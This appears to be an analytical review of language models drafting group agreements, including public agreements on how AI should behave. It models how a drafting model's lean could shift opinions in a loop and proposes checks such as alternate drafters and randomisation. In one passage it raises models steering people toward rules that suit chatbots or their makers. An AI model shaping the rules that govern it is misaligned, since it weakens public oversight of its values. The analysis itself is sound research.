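No published experiment appears to have tested whether a procedural safeguard narrows the gap between two drafters. General warnings failed with individual writers. Reranking reduced the overstatement in their drafts but made the drafts less popular. The evidence for group procedures is indirect.

Measuring a shift requires a record of participants' opinions from before they meet the model. The record also gives the drafter material that no model has influenced, and it is more useful if participants write down their reasons as well as a number. Recording opinions doesn't prevent a shift, though. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for opinions weeks in advance, and their writing assistant still changed people's views. Writing first may offer some protection. The unchanged views in Argyle and colleagues' chats about gun laws are weak evidence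 for this, because the rewordings there took no side.

Using several drafters helps only to the extent that their biases differ. Suppose five models each tilt a text by 10 points in the same direction, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their drafts reduces the error to about 2 points but leaves the 10-point tilt unchanged. This is a realistic worry because Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, although Grok's texts on migration and crime show that some models differ. An organiser could instead have one model write a draft sympathetic to each side. This is technically easy, since a model's edits shifted in predictable directions when Tsirtsis and colleagues put a political viewpoint into its instructions. It is unknown whether groups given such a pair of drafts settle closer to their own centre.

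Critique rounds change the text, and participants prefer the result. In the Habermas Machine trials, they also gave minorities extra weight, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, but this doesn't show that they removed the drafter's lean. In *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025), ChatGPT's proposals began closer to participants' opinions and won agreement sooner, while other proposals matched those opinions only after four or five rounds of feedback. Repeated criticism can therefore bring a draft closer to the group's opinions, but one round, as in the Habermas Machine's sessions, may not be enough. A proper test would give groups different drafters, with and without critiques, and measure whether critiques make the final texts more similar.

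For very large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with a model drafting a statement for each table, then for clusters of tables, then for everyone. People could inspect the text at each stage. In the parliamentary study, summarising in stages fixed the neglect of speakers in the middle but not the partisan imbalance. In the smaller models, that imbalance became measurable only with staged summaries, because a single pass had left out so many speakers of every party. A drafter with a consistent lean could also introduce it at all three stages.

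Human-written alternatives give participants a text that doesn't share the models' habits, which several similar models can't do. In the Habermas Machine trials, members preferred an amateur mediator's statement to the machine's 44% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also propose asking a human facilitator to edit the model's draft, but this is probably less effective. The people in Röttger's study left most drafts of their own opinions unedited, and a facilitator has less reason to notice that someone else's view has shifted. It would be better for a person to write a statement before seeing the model's.

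*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system, not yet tested, that links every clause of a statement to the opinions behind it. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, normally up to three times per round, and people whose views are poorly represented could do so more often. Participants would also have to explicitly approve the statement. To check a link, the system would remove the linked opinion, regenerate the statement and test whether the clause disappears.

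Removing a participant's opinion and regenerating the statement measures how much that participant influenced the text, but an organiser could use the same check to measure the drafter's influence. For example, if a statement on compulsory voting still recommends investment in turnout after the organiser removes every opinion that could have suggested it, the idea came from the model. The organiser would have to generate the text several times with and without those opinions, because a clause can also disappear by chance.

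Organisers can also randomise in the deliberation itself, by assigning half the groups to one drafter and half to another at random. If the two drafters lean in opposite directions, neither can shift the whole assembly toward its views. In an assembly of 200 people like the British one, with 20 groups per drafter and ρ = 0.1, the difference in opinion between the two halves would have to be about 0.47 standard deviations to be detected reliably, or about 0.34 after adjusting for prior views. One assembly could easily miss a smaller influence, but organisers who used the same two drafters repeatedly could combine their results.

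## Agreements about how AI should behave

A language model can also draft agreements for people deciding how language models should behave. Developers need such decisions because they have to choose how a chatbot answers questions about abortion, whether it tells offensive jokes and what it remembers about its users. They write these choices down in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which they train their models to follow.

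In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) argue that rules for how AI should behave should come from processes in which members of the public count equally. They think this would make a developer's power more legitimate and draw on knowledge that a few executives lack. They also rank processes by how much power the public has. At the lower levels, the public only informs the developer, who can ignore the result. At a higher level, the process produces a finished text that takes effect unless the developer vetoes it. Above that, the developer has no veto. The exact wording matters more at each higher level, because fewer people reinterpret it before it reaches the model.

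Asking the public how AI should behave is meant to stop a model's values from depending on whatever its developer and training data happened to put there. But a language model is the obvious candidate for turning thousands of comments into a page of rules, which makes the proposal partly circular. The drafting model's values can enter the text that is supposed to correct them, and anyone who later checks the model against the agreement is partly comparing the model with itself.

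In 2023, Americans discussed two rules about chatbot memory. One would let chatbots use a person's past conversations if the person knows about it. The other adds that the person must be able to see and delete the history. If a group would accept either rule and the model drafts the first, the group's agreement won't include a right to delete. The next model is then trained to treat that agreement as what the public wanted.

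How serious the circularity is depends on how much the model writes, and this has varied widely between exercises.

### Where models did the writing

In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, a model did very little of the writing. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicates, slightly reworded the principles and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic also used one clause to train a model it released. In this kind of training, a model judges answers against the written principles, so it has to interpret them but doesn't choose their content.

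In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman gave the model a larger role. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a girl considering an abortion, then wrote a "values card" describing the value it found behind each answer. Participants later compared cards and said which value was wiser in the situation. About 89% felt well represented, but they were judging values in the model's words, and people in Röttger's study tended to approve drafts that misrepresented them.

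OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used models at almost every step. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, with four model-written answers per request. They ranked the answers, explained their rankings and could write their own criteria for a good answer. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where the public disagreed with its rules.

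OpenAI tried two ways of turning those disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method missed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt, and the participants never saw the final proposals.

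OpenAI found that people agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time, and took this as broad support for the Spec. But the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so people might have agreed with it nearly as often without the Spec. Having the model rank the answers with and without the Spec would have shown how much the Spec contributed to the agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that another base model could give different results.

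In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later used the criteria that the same participants had written and rated. They had language models discard unusable criteria, which left about 15,000 for 986 requests. They published these in full, including typing errors, along with a shorter version in which models, with human review, rewrote and merged the criteria and kept at most four compatible ones per request.

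Condensing can remove guidance, as two examples show. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants had favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that didn't scold, but the short version includes neither. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, a criterion to assess benefits and harms to women became an instruction to "mention" gender equality.

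The short version predicted preferences about as well as the full one, and the two ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time. However, the answers in that test were an original and two rewrites of it, so the test couldn't show whether the criteria missing from the short version would matter for answers that differed more.

### Deliberating through a representative

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents deliberate for users, who don't have to be present. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes the user's opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one of its own. The winning statement is chosen by the same voting rule as in the Habermas Machine. By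 May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, pairs of opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745 without the interview and 0.649 with it. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

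Low and colleagues suspect that a model fills in what it doesn't know about its user with its own default view of the topic. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views anyway. Agents that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied (0.747), which suggests that the default isn't specific to one company's model.

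Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but some may never have read what their agent wrote, so the small number of corrections is weak evidence that the agents were accurate.

### Asking a chatbot about chatbots

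Models can also influence an agreement about AI before anyone drafts it, by discussing the issue with participants. The two memory rules come from Meta's 2023 Community Forum, a deliberative poll of 393 Americans. In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues used 34 of the forum's proposals to compare conversations with models to deliberative polls. Other proposals concerned whether a chatbot playing a comic character may offend people, and whether chatbots should rely mainly on bodies such as the World Health Organization. People's opinions on these proposals shifted after they discussed them with a model, in a pattern similar to the shifts at the forum.

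Ten pleasant minutes with a chatbot could make someone more relaxed about chatbots, whatever they discussed, which is a problem for studying opinions about AI but not about tax policy. This effect is unlikely to explain the resemblance, because the control group chatted about travel and its changes of opinion showed no detectable association with the forum's (p = 0.26). However, that group was only a third as large, so a weak association could have gone undetected.

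Comparison with the travel group can't show whether the models argued for rules that suit chatbots or the companies that make them, because only the other group heard a model discuss the rules it might have to follow. Testing for this would require a third group that learned about the same proposals from people or from human-written briefings.

### The loop in numbers

A calculation shows how far a model could move the public if it drafted agreements that later models adopted. Suppose people's average view is 40 and the model's is 60 on a 0-to-100 scale of how freely chatbots should use what they remember, so the initial gap, g, is 20 points. The agreement lies a share w of the way from people's view to the model's. People then move a share s of the way toward the agreement, and the developer trains the next model to hold exactly the agreed position. For illustration, assume that w is 0.3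 and s is 0.25.

| Round | People before | Model | Agreement | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 46.0 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 42.9 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 42.1 | 41.9 |

In each round, people move by s·w times the current gap, and the gap then shrinks to w(1 − s) times its previous size, which is 22.5% here. Adding up the movements over all rounds gives

total displacement = s·w·g / (1 − w(1 − s)) = 1.5 / 0.775 ≈ 1.9 points

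The model moves about 18 points toward the people, and the people move about 2 points toward the model. With these numbers, the circularity is real but small, and the process mostly does what its supporters want. But the people's shift grows quickly as w increases. They eventually move 5.5 points if w is 0.6, 13.8 points if it is 0.9, and the whole 20 points if it is 1, because the agreement is then just the model's view.

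In all these cases, the final model and the public agree almost perfectly. A developer who surveyed people only at the end would find a well-aligned model but couldn't tell whether the model had adopted the public's views or the public had adopted the model's.

The small result also depends on each new model adopting the agreement. If every new model instead started again at 60, perhaps because it learned from the same kind of text as the last one, people would move almost 11 points in ten rounds with the same w and s, and would keep moving toward 60. The calculation also assumes that opinion shifts are permanent. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect disappeared within months, so the displacement would be smaller if rounds were a year apart.

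### Prior views or considered views?

Whether a displacement of 1.9 points is a fault depends on which views the agreement should reflect. It could reflect the views people held before the model was involved. Low and colleagues describe a formal version of this standard, from Jarrett and others, in which an AI representative is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached had the person taken part. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide which changes of mind are improvements, which is a considerable advantage when the subject is AI, because the developer has an interest in that decision.

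Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created DeliberationBench, use deliberative polls as their standard instead of unchanged views. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they point out that a developer who rewarded models for leaving opinions alone might get models that stop people from changing their minds when they want to. A good process also shouldn't preserve a view about memory rules held by someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can store conversations.

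As Kroner Dale and colleagues state, this assumes that opinion changes in the polls come mainly from information, reflection and discussion, and that another random sample of the public would change its mind in a similar way. Another difficulty for chatbot rules is that the poll came from Meta, which makes chatbots. Its results may be sound, but a standard for judging the influence of AI companies would be more convincing if it came from someone else.

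The two positions conflict less if they apply to different texts. A paragraph that carries a participant's name should accurately state the view that person holds when they sign it. The final agreement can reasonably reflect views that people formed during the process, provided they had sources other than the drafting model to learn from.

When a user edits an opinion on Habermolt, the edit doesn't show whether the agent had misreported the user or the user has changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which happened. The answers would help, though people whose views shifted without their noticing may say that the agent misreported them.

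### Should there be one agreement?

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. In *Ethics and Information Technology* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can be useful in deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. Habermas thought that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, but he called consensus "unattainable" and expected every result to remain open to challenge. The machine cannot end a session by reporting that the members' positions are irreconcilable.

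Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats people's preferences as already formed, when arguing with one another should help people form them. Participants don't control the agenda either. A model generated the questions from examples written by Google DeepMind's researchers, who then removed questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. The examples included whether horoscopes are good for people, but he notes that they didn't include the regulation of large technology companies. If a developer commissions a deliberation about its own products, such an omission could matter more than the drafting.

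People may also trust the machine too readily. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that participants who think a machine is neutral may examine its statements less critically, which would make it a "consensus machine". In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) suggest that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices, such as how the system ranks statements. Neither paper tests this idea. An experiment could show people the same statement and tell some of them that a person wrote it.

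Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, answered several of these objections in 2026. They wrote that common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could become the agenda for a later vote. They describe the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise or reject, not as binding policy. They also see an advantage in keeping participants apart, since people may be more honest when nobody else is watching.

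These answers show that a drafting model could serve a group that disagrees, but the machine in the trials was trained to produce statements that participants would endorse, and it always produced a winning statement. Reporting disagreement doesn't remove the drafter's influence, because the model still selects which disagreements to mention and how to describe them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI might propose plans that no participant had thought of. This could help a group that is stuck, but in a deliberation about AI it would let the model propose rules for its own behavior.

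Unlike a street, which is either open or closed to cars, a chatbot can behave differently for different people, so people don't always need to reach a single agreement about how it should behave. OpenAI says that some disagreements among its participants reflect cultural divides, so no single default can satisfy everyone, and that future work could define several defaults. Several defaults would suit questions of tone or humour, but they wouldn't settle rules that protect other people, such as whether a chatbot should help with political manipulation.

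### Would the agreement survive another drafter?

One way to judge whether an agreement belongs to the participants is to ask whether they would have reached it with a different drafter. If so, the particular model that wrote the text can't have influenced it much. This test doesn't require a definition of neutrality, and organisers can run a rough version by giving the same opinions to several models.

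The test fails when the available models lean the same way. Suppose people's average view is 40 and three drafters lean toward 58, 60 and 62. With w at 0.3, their agreements land at 45.4, 46 and 46.6. Changing the drafter moves the agreement by only about a point, although each version is around 6 points from where people started. The similar opinions from Habermolt's externally hosted agents and the earlier comparisons of models' writing suggest that this can happen in practice. It seems especially likely on questions about AI, because most models come from companies with similar commercial interests.

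Vague texts also pass too easily, since almost any drafter could get a group to agree that chatbots should be honest and respectful. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found that statements the agents recognised as their own tended to be less specific. The site's method did best on representation, but two judging models gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them. An organiser who kept only what every drafter wrote would probably end up with principles that leave the difficult choices to the developer.

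The comparison also shows that replacing the drafter isn't enough if another model judges the result. One method asked a model for a specific statement, and the two judges decided whether each agent would prefer it to an ordinary summary. OpenAI's model picked the statement in 26% of its clear verdicts, and Anthropic's picked it in 87%. In an exercise like OpenAI's, organisers would need to replace the models that write the answers and interpret the rules, as well as the one that proposes changes.

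The test can be too strict when a group would accept a range of texts. Two human chairs would also have produced different texts, and the members could still regard either as their own. Organisers can learn more from a failure by comparing individual clauses. If one drafter includes the right to delete a chatbot's memory and another leaves it out, the participants haven't settled that question, and the organisers can put it to a vote.

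The test is much harder to pass by accident if the drafters include models told to take opposite sides, as well as people. CoVal makes this possible for one set of rules about AI because Hitzig and colleagues published the participants' original criteria. Other researchers could give those criteria to several models and to people who disagree with one another, have each choose four rules per request, and ask the public to decide wherever the lists differ.
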